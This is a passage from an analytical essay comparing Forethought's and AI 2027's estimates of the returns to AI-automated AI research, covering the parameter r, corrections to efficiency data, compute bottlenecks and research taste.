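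This test measures capabilities by scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one number. Across models trained with different amounts of compute, scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of compute. The paper concludes that one extra point would have to make researchers about 15 per cent more productive for the loop to sustain itself. For Anthropic, replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have to make researchers 15 per cent more productive.

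The actual gain appears to be smaller. Even if AI had made research four times as productive over the past two years, which is very likely an overestimate according to the paper, each point would have raised research productivity by only 9 per cent. On these figures, AI currently contributes too little to research to make progress accelerate by itself.

The test doesn't require deciding how many copies of a researcher a smarter model is worth, but its result still depends on r. Its threshold of 15 per cent is almost exactly 1 divided by 6.5, which corresponds to a return to research of about 1. If the return were 1.7, within the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would fall to 9 per cent and the loop would be very close to sustaining itself. The test also measures research that people still largely direct. A model that adds 9 per cent to a human team's output could add much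 more once it no longer has to wait for them.

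## Why one reading gives r = 1.2 and another gives 4

Forethought's median r of 1.2 is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition only because five large corrections to that estimate nearly cancel out. Two almost triple it, and the other three then cut the result by about 70 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland's r of 4 comes from their judgement of how long humans would need for one step in AI research skill.

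### Five corrections

Davidson and Houlden correct the image-recognition estimate in this order:

| Correction | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | None | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| The supply of experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of the hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
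| Earlier AI uses up some of the gains by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The last correction looks like a fixed subtraction, but its size depends on r. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero over ten orders of magnitude of software improvement, and they expect three of those by 2030. This removes three-tenths of r, whatever its value, so the whole calculation is a single product:

1.4 × 2 × 1.45 × 0.75 × 9/16 × 0.7 ≈ 1.2

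Leaving out one correction at a time shows how much each matters. The last column keeps Forethought's spread, a factor of three on either side of the median.

| Correction left out | Median r | Chance that r starts above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58 per cent |
| More capable AI | 0.6 | 27 per cent |
| Post-training | 0.8 | 41 per cent |
| Experiment compute | 1.6 | 71 per cent |
| Scale of hardware | 2.1 | 84 per cent |
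| Gains used up by 2030 | 1.7 | 74 per cent |

The median would fall below 1 without either of the upward corrections and rise to 4 without the three downward ones. The match with AI 2027's headline value of 4 is a coincidence.

The starting estimate matters just as much, because r changes in proportion to it. Davidson and Houlden mention a preliminary Epoch AI analysis that suggested a somewhat higher r for language models, but they left it out as speculative and probably minor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that training efficiency and research staff have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the starting value 1. With the same five corrections, r would be about 0.9.

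Fields with good efficiency data may also be unrepresentative. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI repeat Katja Grace's warning about her own comparison of software and hardware progress over several decades. She thought her estimates were probably optimistic, partly because progress tends to be faster on problems with good measures.

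### What a more capable researcher is worth

If a company doubles its training efficiency, it can train a model with twice as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden estimated how many doublings in the number of copies of the old model would be as useful as the resulting gain in capability. Toy machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7, while studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden gave the experiments more weight and chose 2.

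A value of 1.7 would give a final r of 1.0, and 2.5 would give 1.5. Neither kind of evidence directly measures how much faster a better AI would do AI research.

Davidson tried another check in an online discussion of the paper. His median assumptions imply that ten times as much effective compute makes research four times faster. When he combined AI 2027's survey of researchers with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much compute separates weaker experts from stronger ones, he got a speedup of only 2.2 times. Davidson said he might have given capability too much weight, though in Greenblatt's estimate part of the extra compute goes to more copies and faster thinking, which makes the capability gain look smaller. Taken at face value, the lower figure would reduce the correction from 2 to about 1.1 and the final r to about 0.7.

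Figures from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* are closer to Davidson's original assumption. Ten times as much compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the paper's generous estimate of a 9 per cent productivity gain per point, 15 points would make researchers about 3.7 times as productive. That estimate is for people working with AI, not for AI doing the research alone.

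### Post-training and experiments

Post-training covers improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding. Davidson and Houlden point out that these can make AI more capable and faster at thinking, but the gains may run out quickly unless the underlying model also improves. Their increase of 45 per cent is a judgement about how to balance these two points.

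Some evidence suggests it is about the right size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute. Epoch AI estimates a 22,000-fold efficiency gain for language models between 2012 and 2023, and another factor of ten would increase the number of doublings by 23 per cent. Other post-training methods could plausibly supply the rest.

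But reasoning models cost much more to run, which matters to a company that wants to run as many AI researchers as possible. Post-training also needs its own researchers. If their number grew faster than the rest of the workforce, total research input grew faster too, and the correction should be smaller.

The reduction from 4 to 3 accounts for past growth in the number of experiments researchers could run. Davidson and Houlden keep this reduction small because they think the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. Leading models have grown along with the supply of compute, so companies can't run many more of these large experiments than before. Post-training experiments also depend less on compute.

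### Gains that appear only at larger scale

The reduction from 3 to 1.7 accounts for past improvements that work only at larger scales. Davidson and Houlden suspect that researchers have been making the easy gains at each new scale.

To estimate how much larger training runs inflate measured progress, Davidson and Houlden compare Epoch AI's 9-month doubling time for image-recognition efficiency with OpenAI's 16-month one. Larger training runs could not inflate OpenAI's measure of progress, because OpenAI held performance fixed. But its training runs got smaller as the algorithms improved, so it did not measure progress on fixed hardware either. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that such progress might have been slightly faster.

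To test the effect of scale on language models, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without well-known improvements. They found that most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements raised it by a factor of 7.9, far less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

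Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading language-model design before 2017, at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated that an early transformer would need 352 times less compute than an LSTM. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training data reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, and both produce larger gains at larger scales.

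The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have improved the LSTM's results, and they ran no experiments on training data. But their result is strong evidence that a single efficiency figure cannot describe progress at every scale.

For a company with fixed compute, r may be lower than 1.2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites rates from Gundlach and colleagues of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If the small-scale rate is what researchers could achieve without growing compute, the correction for scale would be 0.44 instead of 0.56, and the final r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.9.

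That calculation may go too far, because the company in Forethought's model has an enormous supply of chips, even though that supply has stopped growing. If its AI researchers found a design that improved on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, they would immediately get the benefit that the design gives at large scale.

The frontier rate includes gains that came from growing compute without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only part of their network for each word. If companies kept training larger versions of the same design, its measured efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of two. The 63 per cent growth would stop if compute were held fixed.

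An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the compute supply. For example, a company with 100 units of compute would benefit from improving its algorithms from 50 to 100 (in arbitrary units), but not from 100 to 1,000. The effective r would fall to zero once the algorithms reached that limit.

The same appendix gives a more optimistic explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected their companies to keep buying compute. If their compute stopped growing, they could look for algorithms that suited the chips they had. The past record is not enough to tell these explanations apart, because the leading companies have not gone long without adding compute.

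### Gains used up before automation

The final reduction, from 1.7 to 1.2, assumes that today's software is ten orders of magnitude below its ceiling. This does not quite match the rest of Forethought's paper. The main simulation puts the median ceiling 11 orders of magnitude above ASARA, and the version that starts with earlier AI puts it 14 above the starting point. If today's software were 14 orders of magnitude below the ceiling, the three orders of magnitude of progress before 2030 would lower r by about a fifth, to 1.3.

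AI 2027's earlier date for automation explains little of the difference between 1.2 and 4. Davidson and Houlden expect an order of magnitude of progress about every two years, so if full automation arrived in 2027, their method would still give an r below 1.5.

### A check without capability gains

Converting capability into copies is speculative, so Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from running efficiency alone. They start again from 1.4 and first convert training efficiency into running efficiency. If researchers halve a model's size without losing performance, running it takes half as much computation. Training it takes a quarter as much, because each piece of data takes half the computation and the smaller model needs half as much data. Other improvements reduce the computation for training and running equally. Davidson and Houlden therefore lower r to about 1.

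They then raise their estimate of r to between 1 and 2 to account for methods that cut running costs after training, and conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1. These methods include training a small model to imitate a large one, sending easy tasks to smaller models, removing unneeded parameters, storing numbers less precisely and reusing earlier calculations.

This check leaves out all three reductions in the main calculation, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Applying them would lower the range to 0.3–0.6. The two compute-related reductions could be too large, because work on running costs may need fewer large experiments. But the reduction for gains used up by 2030 should still apply, and that alone would give a range of 0.7–1.4. The case for acceleration without capability gains is therefore weak.

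### Measuring up and measuring down

Researchers can measure the gain from a new algorithm in two ways. They can measure down, by finding how much less compute the new algorithm needs to match the old one's performance, or measure up, by finding how much more compute the old algorithm would need to match the new one's. The two measurements agree if both algorithms benefit equally from extra compute. If the new one benefits more, measuring up gives the larger gain.

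Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson relies too much on measuring down. They argue that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still never play as well as the best chess programs. Likewise, old AI methods might not reach some new capabilities with any amount of compute or data. They therefore think doubling r is too small an adjustment for capability gains.

The chess example suggests that some learners have a ceiling, but it's a poor guide to r. Carlsen can't add computing power to his brain, whereas an old chess program can run on faster chips. In their Stockfish analysis, Erdil and colleagues treated each doubling of compute as adding the same number of Elo points, however well the program already played. If that holds, measuring up and measuring down give the same answer.

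The comparison of transformers with LSTMs is better evidence for Kokotajlo and Lifland. Counted in doublings, the transformer's 29-fold advantage at the better level of performance is 1.6 times its 7.9-fold advantage at the modest level, and the extrapolated 352-fold advantage is 2.8 times the 7.9-fold one. But Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017, and the modern one's advantage hardly changed with scale. So measuring up would raise r substantially only if breakthroughs like the transformer kept arriving.

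This also suggests that Forethought's correction for fixed scale may be too large. OpenAI's 16-month figure was measured on training runs that kept shrinking. If image-recognition algorithms also improved more at larger scales, the figure understates progress on fixed hardware.

Forethought's factor of 2 converts a gain in effective compute into extra copies of a researcher, whereas measuring up could show that the gain itself was larger. To raise the final r from 1.2 to 4 by changing this factor alone, Davidson and Houlden would have to replace 2 with about 6.7. At their value of p, each doubling of effective compute would then make research four times faster, while under their own assumptions the same speedup requires a tenfold increase.

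Davidson suggested a way to measure directly how much newer methods improve a model trained with the same compute. Researchers could train the best possible model today with the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-2 or GPT-3, then use the scaling trends of the time to estimate how much compute the original methods would have needed to match it. He knew of no such data. A large gap between the two amounts of compute would support a higher r, particularly if the new model was also much better at AI research.

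### Where AI 2027's 4 comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the argument about measuring up to explain why their r is higher than Davidson's, but they did not calculate their value of 4 from it. They worked backwards from the 5 years they thought humans would need to get from a median to a superhuman researcher. They had based those 5 years on their 4-year guess for the first gap.

The other main input was how much faster research would go with the best researchers than with median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed fourfold. They then asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the median answer was 6.25-fold. They used about fivefold in their calculation.

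With 10 years of earlier research and a fivefold gain, r depends only on h, the number of human-only years for the step:

r = ln 5 / ln(1 + h/10)

| Human-only years for the step | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 |
| 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 1.0 |

The 80 per cent interval for the step is 1 to 25 years, and r is above 1 throughout that range. The same calculation would imply slowing progress only if humans needed more than 40 years. Together, the 5-year judgement and the survey answer imply strongly accelerating returns.

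The resulting r restates the judgement about human-only years in a form that researchers can compare with efficiency data, so it is not independent evidence that returns are high. The comparison is still useful, because an r of 17 would have been a good reason to reconsider a 1-year estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland made such a comparison and noted that 4 was at the high end of Davidson's calculations.

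Davidson and Houlden start from a measurement and add several judgements, while Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a judgement about the future, so the gap between 1.2 and 4 doesn't show that two measurements disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland's judgement could contain information missing from efficiency data, such as which research skills an AI would still lack and how developers might teach them.

### Whether stacked guesses give false precision

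One reader objected online that Forethought's forecast was far more detailed than its evidence justified. For example, they asked why fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30, rather than 300 or 3 million. Much of the evidence for the initial speed-up came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. The reader worried that equations and a Monte Carlo simulation would make people think such guesses constrained the forecast more than they did.

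Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code and the paper was long because he had tried to estimate each input in several ways. He agreed that his range for the software ceiling was too narrow and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He also removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper's conclusion about the size of the explosion. An earlier draft contained more warnings, but reviewers found them excessive.

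Davidson defended the equations because they let other people see the reasoning and change the inputs, which an unexplained guess would not. In the same discussion, for example, another reader noticed that the upper estimates for gains beyond human learning added up to 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 stated in the paper. Davidson corrected the total. When he tested an upper limit of 16 instead of the 10 he had used, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from about 15 per cent to about 25 per cent.

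Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r is wide enough if the errors are moderate and unrelated. The interval for the image-recognition estimate is a factor of about 1.7 either way. If each of the five corrections could also be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 2.9, close to the factor of 3 in Forethought's range. It would be larger if the errors tended to go in the same direction, as they might for the two corrections for growing compute.

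The median of 1.2 is much less informative than the range. A 20 per cent error in any one of the five corrections could lower the median to about 1, and nobody knows any of them that precisely. We can't tell from the evidence whether r is 1.2, which would make progress speed up, or 0.9, which would make it slow down.

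## What a fixed supply of experiment compute allows

However many AI researchers a company has, they still need to test their ideas. Each experiment occupies chips for hours or weeks, and both forecasts hold the supply of chips fixed. Two of Forethought's five corrections to r account for this limit, and together they reduce r from 4 to 1.7.

Running the AI researchers takes relatively few chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a leading company to have the equivalent of about 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. On 5 per cent of them, it could run 200,000 copies of its AI, which would do as much work as 50,000 of the best human researchers sped up 30 times. The company would still have nearly all its chips for training and experiments, but at least 900 times as much research labour would be sharing them.

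A fixed supply of experiment compute limits how much research speeds up when AI takes it over, and may also prevent further growth in AI labour from speeding it up again.

### The first jump in speed

To estimate the superhuman coder's progress multiplier of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times faster. The rest of the work speeds up much less, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide what the results mean. They guess how much a research team would gain from nearly instant coding:

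| Effect of the superhuman coder | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| The company can concentrate its compute on one project at a time | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| AI catches bugs and stops failing experiments early | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Each experiment tests more variables | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| All the copies have the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

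The first and largest gain comes from giving the best team all of a company's chips, which are now divided among several teams. At present, a team that got all the chips instead of a fifth would work only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would be idle or doing less important work while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could work nearly five times faster.

Multiplied together, the guesses give 5.8, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland use 5.

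When they extended this list to the superhuman AI researcher, they got 417. The largest additions were for research taste: a factor of 2 to 8 because many more AIs would think about each decision, and 1.5 to 5 because each would have better judgement. They discarded 417 as too high, and they acknowledge that this casts some doubt on the 5, which comes from the same method.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used two other methods to estimate the superhuman researcher's multiplier of 25. The first starts with a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster. Its chips are no faster, so each researcher has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of their own working time. Kokotajlo and Lifland used an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, who estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 0.6 times their current speed, with a range of 0.2 to 1.

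Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure from 0.6 to 0.4 because research at the leading companies probably depends more on compute. They then estimated that a thirtieth of the compute would reduce research speed to 22 per cent of its original level. At that efficiency, researchers who work 30 times faster would make progress about 7 times faster.

Having 30 times as many researchers adds a factor of 3, and making them all as good as the best adds a factor of 2.5. The 2.5 comes from the survey of eight researchers, whose median answer was that replacing median researchers with the best ones would give a 6.25-fold gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the square root of that gain because a real company already has some excellent researchers. They then roughly halved the total, to 26, because copies of one AI would be less diverse than a human team.

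The adjustment from 0.6 to 0.4 greatly changes the final multiplier. If each tenfold cut in compute slowed research by the same proportion, the poll's unadjusted median would give a multiplier of about 55, and its lowest answer about 11.

The other method uses interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague, working 30 times faster, which is also how Forethought defines ASARA. The interviewees thought overall AI progress would be 1.5 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because only about half of recent progress came from software. They then applied the same factor of 2.5 for better researchers and got a speedup of 24 times.

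The close match between 26 and 24 gives only limited support to either figure, because both include the same 2.5 and the rest comes from eleven people's guesses and the forecasters' own adjustments. Interviewees were also told that compute would keep growing at its recent rate, but both forecasts hold it fixed.

Davidson and Houlden use much of the same evidence for their median speed-up of 8. They get 10 from the interviews after the same doubling. When the five researchers estimated the gains from different sources separately, their answers multiplied to 14, or 28 for software alone. The poll on reduced compute gives 21, the product of 7 from faster thinking and 3 from extra researchers.

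They also check the speed-up against their own growth equation, which gives labour and compute fixed weights of 0.5 each. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas model. Thirty times as many researchers would duplicate some of each other's work, so the equation reduces their contribution by λ, which is 0.6, as well as by labour's weight. Faster thinking causes no duplication, so only labour's weight applies:

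30^(0.5×0.6) × 30^0.5 = 30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

All four estimates for ASARA are therefore above 8. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements. Using 15 instead would make everything in their simulation happen almost twice as fast.

### A limit that labour cannot lift

If labour and compute have fixed weights, adding labour always helps, even when a million researchers are already waiting for chips. This follows from the assumed elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent.

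An elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute gives the fixed weights in Forethought's model. Above 1, labour can replace compute easily enough that a fixed supply of chips never seriously limits progress. Below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of one eventually limits what any amount of the other can achieve.

Let L and C be labour and compute as multiples of their levels before automation, and let σ be the elasticity. If the two inputs start with equal weights, research input R is:

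R = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With C fixed at 1, research input can never exceed:

R_max = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research input. At 0.8, the cap is 16 times. AI 2027's progress multiplier compares AI with humans who have the same software and chips, so the cap applies to it too. A cap of 16 would rule out the multiplier of 25 for the superhuman researcher and the later multipliers of 250 and 2,000. The cap reaches 250 at an elasticity of about 0.89 and 2,000 at about 0.92.

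Compute would become a serious constraint well before research reached the cap. At an elasticity of 0.9, the cap is 512, but reaching 250 would take about 5 billion times the original labour. At an elasticity of 1, reaching 250 would take 62,500 times the original labour.

A low elasticity also reduces r. In the growth equation, r is proportional to labour's weight, α. If labour and compute are complements, that weight falls as labour becomes abundant. The table shows what would happen if the two had equal weights before automation and ASARA then multiplied labour by 900:

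| Elasticity | Cap on research input | Research input with 900 times the labour | r afterwards, if it was 1.2 | r afterwards, if it was 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 30 times | 1.2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 16 times | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 8 times | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 4.5 times | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Forethought's median forecast is very sensitive to this assumption. An r of 1.2 would stay above 1 after the jump only if the elasticity were above 0.95. AI 2027's headline r of 4 would stay above 1 with an elasticity as low as about 0.78.

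A cap on the multiplier matters most when it is low. In AI 2027's central case, AI does the last stretch of work, which would take humans alone 114 years, in five and a half months. If the multiplier rose to 250 and stopped there, the work would take about eight months. If it stayed at 25, the work would take more than four and a half years.

### Erdil and Barnett's objection

Erdil and Barnett argue for a low elasticity in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They say AI research needs both thought and experimental data, and that each is less useful without the other. If so, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would soon run short of experimental data. The company would then have to get more chips, which takes physical work across a long supply chain.

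They had no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution in AI research, so they used one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. They thought an elasticity this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

They don't show the calculation, but the falling weight of labour gives a similar answer. At an elasticity of 0.7, a tenfold increase in labour reduces its weight from 0.5 to 0.27, so r falls by almost half. If r starts below about 1.8, it therefore drops below 1 before labour has grown tenfold. This applies to Forethought's median but not to AI 2027's headline value.

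Erdil and Barnett's other evidence does not directly measure how easily better researchers could replace experiments. AI has had faster growth in experiment compute than other kinds of software and also faster software progress, both at three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter. Programming libraries and AI coding tools have automated much research work without greatly accelerating science, which is evidence that research tasks depend on one another.

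Erdil and Barnett call all this evidence low-quality. They accept that the elasticity in AI research could be 1 or higher, but think a software explosion should be considered unlikely until there is better data.

Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He considers compute the best objection to an explosion but doubts that evidence from factories is a good guide to AI research. Estimates for the wider economy often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Finally, AI researchers can learn how to improve their algorithms from small-scale experiments, whereas a washing-machine factory can't learn how to make a better product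 by running a miniature production line.

Davidson also points out that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. A factory might take years to do this, but fast AI researchers might take days or weeks. They could also concentrate on the kinds of research that need the least compute, such as better scaffolding.

Davidson's strongest reason for a higher elasticity is that a low one would imply a low maximum speed. At an elasticity of 0.7, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about five or six times faster. He finds a maximum below 10 times implausible and has some doubts about anything below 30 times. He therefore puts the elasticity between about 0.83 (a maximum of 32 times) and 1.

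However, Davidson reverses the usual calculation by inferring the elasticity from how much he thinks abundant labour would speed up research. That judgement comes partly from talking to AI researchers about gains like those in AI 2027's list, so his elasticity isn't independent support for the estimates of the first jump.

Davidson also argues that compute would make little difference within this range until labour had grown more than 1,000-fold. But it already makes a substantial difference when ASARA arrives, since 900 times the labour raises research input about 10-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 30-fold at 1. Davidson gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

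### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies could easily use compute in place of people, they should have responded by buying much more of it per employee.

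Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that elasticity, labour and compute would substitute for each other so well that a fixed supply of chips could not stop an explosion. Compute's weight would drop out of the condition for acceleration, which would become λ/β > 1. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, λ/β is 2.4.

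Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, so the relevant input is research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, additional researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments, and progress could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find.

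The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. A chip-hour buys far more computation than it did in 2014, but leading models have grown so much that experiments near their size have become more expensive, even relative to wages. In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. A growing share suggests that an input and labour can replace each other if the input is getting cheaper, but that they can't if it is getting more expensive.

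Most of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks show the same contrast. For DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, the two estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although the estimate is now below 1.

The data on research compute are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second estimate, the number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes, so the data can't show how companies traded experiments against researchers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has a different problem, because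 taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed the result if raw compute were the right measure.

The informal polls provide another rough estimate. The six researchers' median estimates were that they would work at 0.6 times their usual speed with a tenth of the compute, and at only 1.18 times their usual speed with ten times as much. If the inputs had fixed weights, the proportional gain from more compute should have matched the proportional loss from less. The smaller gain is consistent with labour and compute being complements. Fitting the formula to both medians, and letting the weights vary, gives an elasticity of about 0.63 and caps the multiplier at about 38. At that cap, AI 2027's last five and a half months would take at least three years.

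But small changes in the answers greatly change the cap. In a larger Twitter poll, with 185 responses, the median gain from ten times the compute was near the top of the range from 1.2 to 2 times. Combining a gain of 2 with Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted figure of 0.4 gives an elasticity of about 0.84 and a cap of nearly 300. A cap that high would lengthen the takeoff by only a few months. The polls are compatible with either outcome, and respondents answered for their own research, not their company's.

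The cap also depends on the weight given to compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates this weight from compute's share of spending on AI research, which it puts at 59 to 75 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.8, raising the weight from a half to two-thirds lowers the cap from 16 to 5.

Work from 2026 has not settled the question. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, but deliberately leaves experiment compute out of the model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experiment compute as a possible bottleneck and cites Whitfill and Wu.

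### Whether experiments can shrink

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how large an experiment has to be. Forethought's March paper pointed out that better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. If that requirement fell as fast as AI labour grew, neither input would run short, the elasticity would hardly matter, and r would again be λ/β.

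This works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments that train models of a fixed capability. Suppose instead that a useful experiment always takes 1 per cent of the company's chips for a month. As the company's algorithms become more efficient, each experiment trains a better model, but the company can still run only 100 experiments a month.

Davidson argues that the past decade contradicts the claim that experiments near the size of the largest training runs are the bottleneck on algorithmic progress. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago. If they were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

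This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which no number of extra researchers could have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate elasticity such as 0.8, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same decade. Some of the measured progress also came from the larger scale itself, as Gundlach and colleagues found with transformers.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) considers AI 2027's fast takeoff and reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. An AI company with fixed compute could still make many small improvements that take little compute to test, but it might find few replacements for the transformer.

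Researchers can avoid some large experiments if they can predict their results from small ones. Whitfill and Wu include this skill in their model. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the full size, they can do a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. A constant advantage doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. But if AI kept getting better at these predictions, the effective number of experiments would keep growing with a fixed number of chips.

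### Better research taste

Kokotajlo and Lifland make a broader version of this argument. They agree that a company would soon run into limits on compute if AI only wrote code faster, but they expect AI to get past those limits through better research taste. If each experiment produces twice as much progress, progress can be twice as fast on the same chips.

Better research taste therefore raises the cap. At an elasticity of 0.8, adding labour of the present quality can multiply research input by at most 16. If better taste made every experiment ten times as valuable, the limit would be 160. AI 2027 requires roughly this kind of improvement, because its multiplier rises from 25 to 250 to 2,000 after the company already has an enormous workforce.

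The argument is also a reply to a common objection based on Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. If running experiments takes half of all research time, for example, automating everything else can at most double the pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this limit holds only if the company keeps running the same experiments. An AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace without running any of them faster.

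The reply is valid but incomplete, because it treats progress as the value of each experiment multiplied by the number of experiments. Some results are hard to get without large experiments. A researcher with excellent judgement may know which new architecture to try but still need a large training run to find out whether it works.

AI 2027's rise from 25 to 250 assumes that taste improves tenfold, based on the surveyed gap of 3.25 times between the best and median researchers. Reaching 2,000 takes an 80-fold improvement, or almost four such gaps multiplied together. Kokotajlo and Lifland think taste can reach at least 1,000 times the best human's level.

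Their evidence for the human range is the survey, their conversations with researchers at leading companies, and the very high salaries those companies pay their best people. All of it suggests good judgement is valuable. But a researcher with a strong reputation may also get more compute and better colleagues, which would make differences in taste look larger than they are, and salaries also reward engineering and leadership.

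Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate to estimate research taste beyond the human range. Differences in taste between researchers do not seem to shrink towards the top, so Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that the best humans are near a limit. They suggest that the best researcher across a thousand or a million Earths might have ten times the taste of the best one alive. AI designers could also change things that vary little among humans, such as brain size and how the brain learns. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this reasoning highly speculative.

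A simple example shows why 1,000 times is a demanding figure. Suppose one in twenty of a company's experiments leads to a useful improvement. An AI that could always identify the successful ones in advance would get 20 times as many improvements from the same compute. To do better, it would have to think of experiments that human researchers would not have proposed and that produce larger improvements. This may well be possible, since a single idea such as the transformer can be worth more than hundreds of ordinary ones, but nobody has measured how many such ideas remain to be found with a fixed supply of chips.

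Research taste may also depend on compute. People develop it partly by seeing how experiments turn out, and an AI would probably need to do the same. It could start with the results of every experiment the company had already run, which no human has time to study, and then practise on small new ones. If the lessons from small experiments stopped applying at larger scales, its taste would improve only as fast as the company could run large ones.

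## How the AI 2027 authors revised their model

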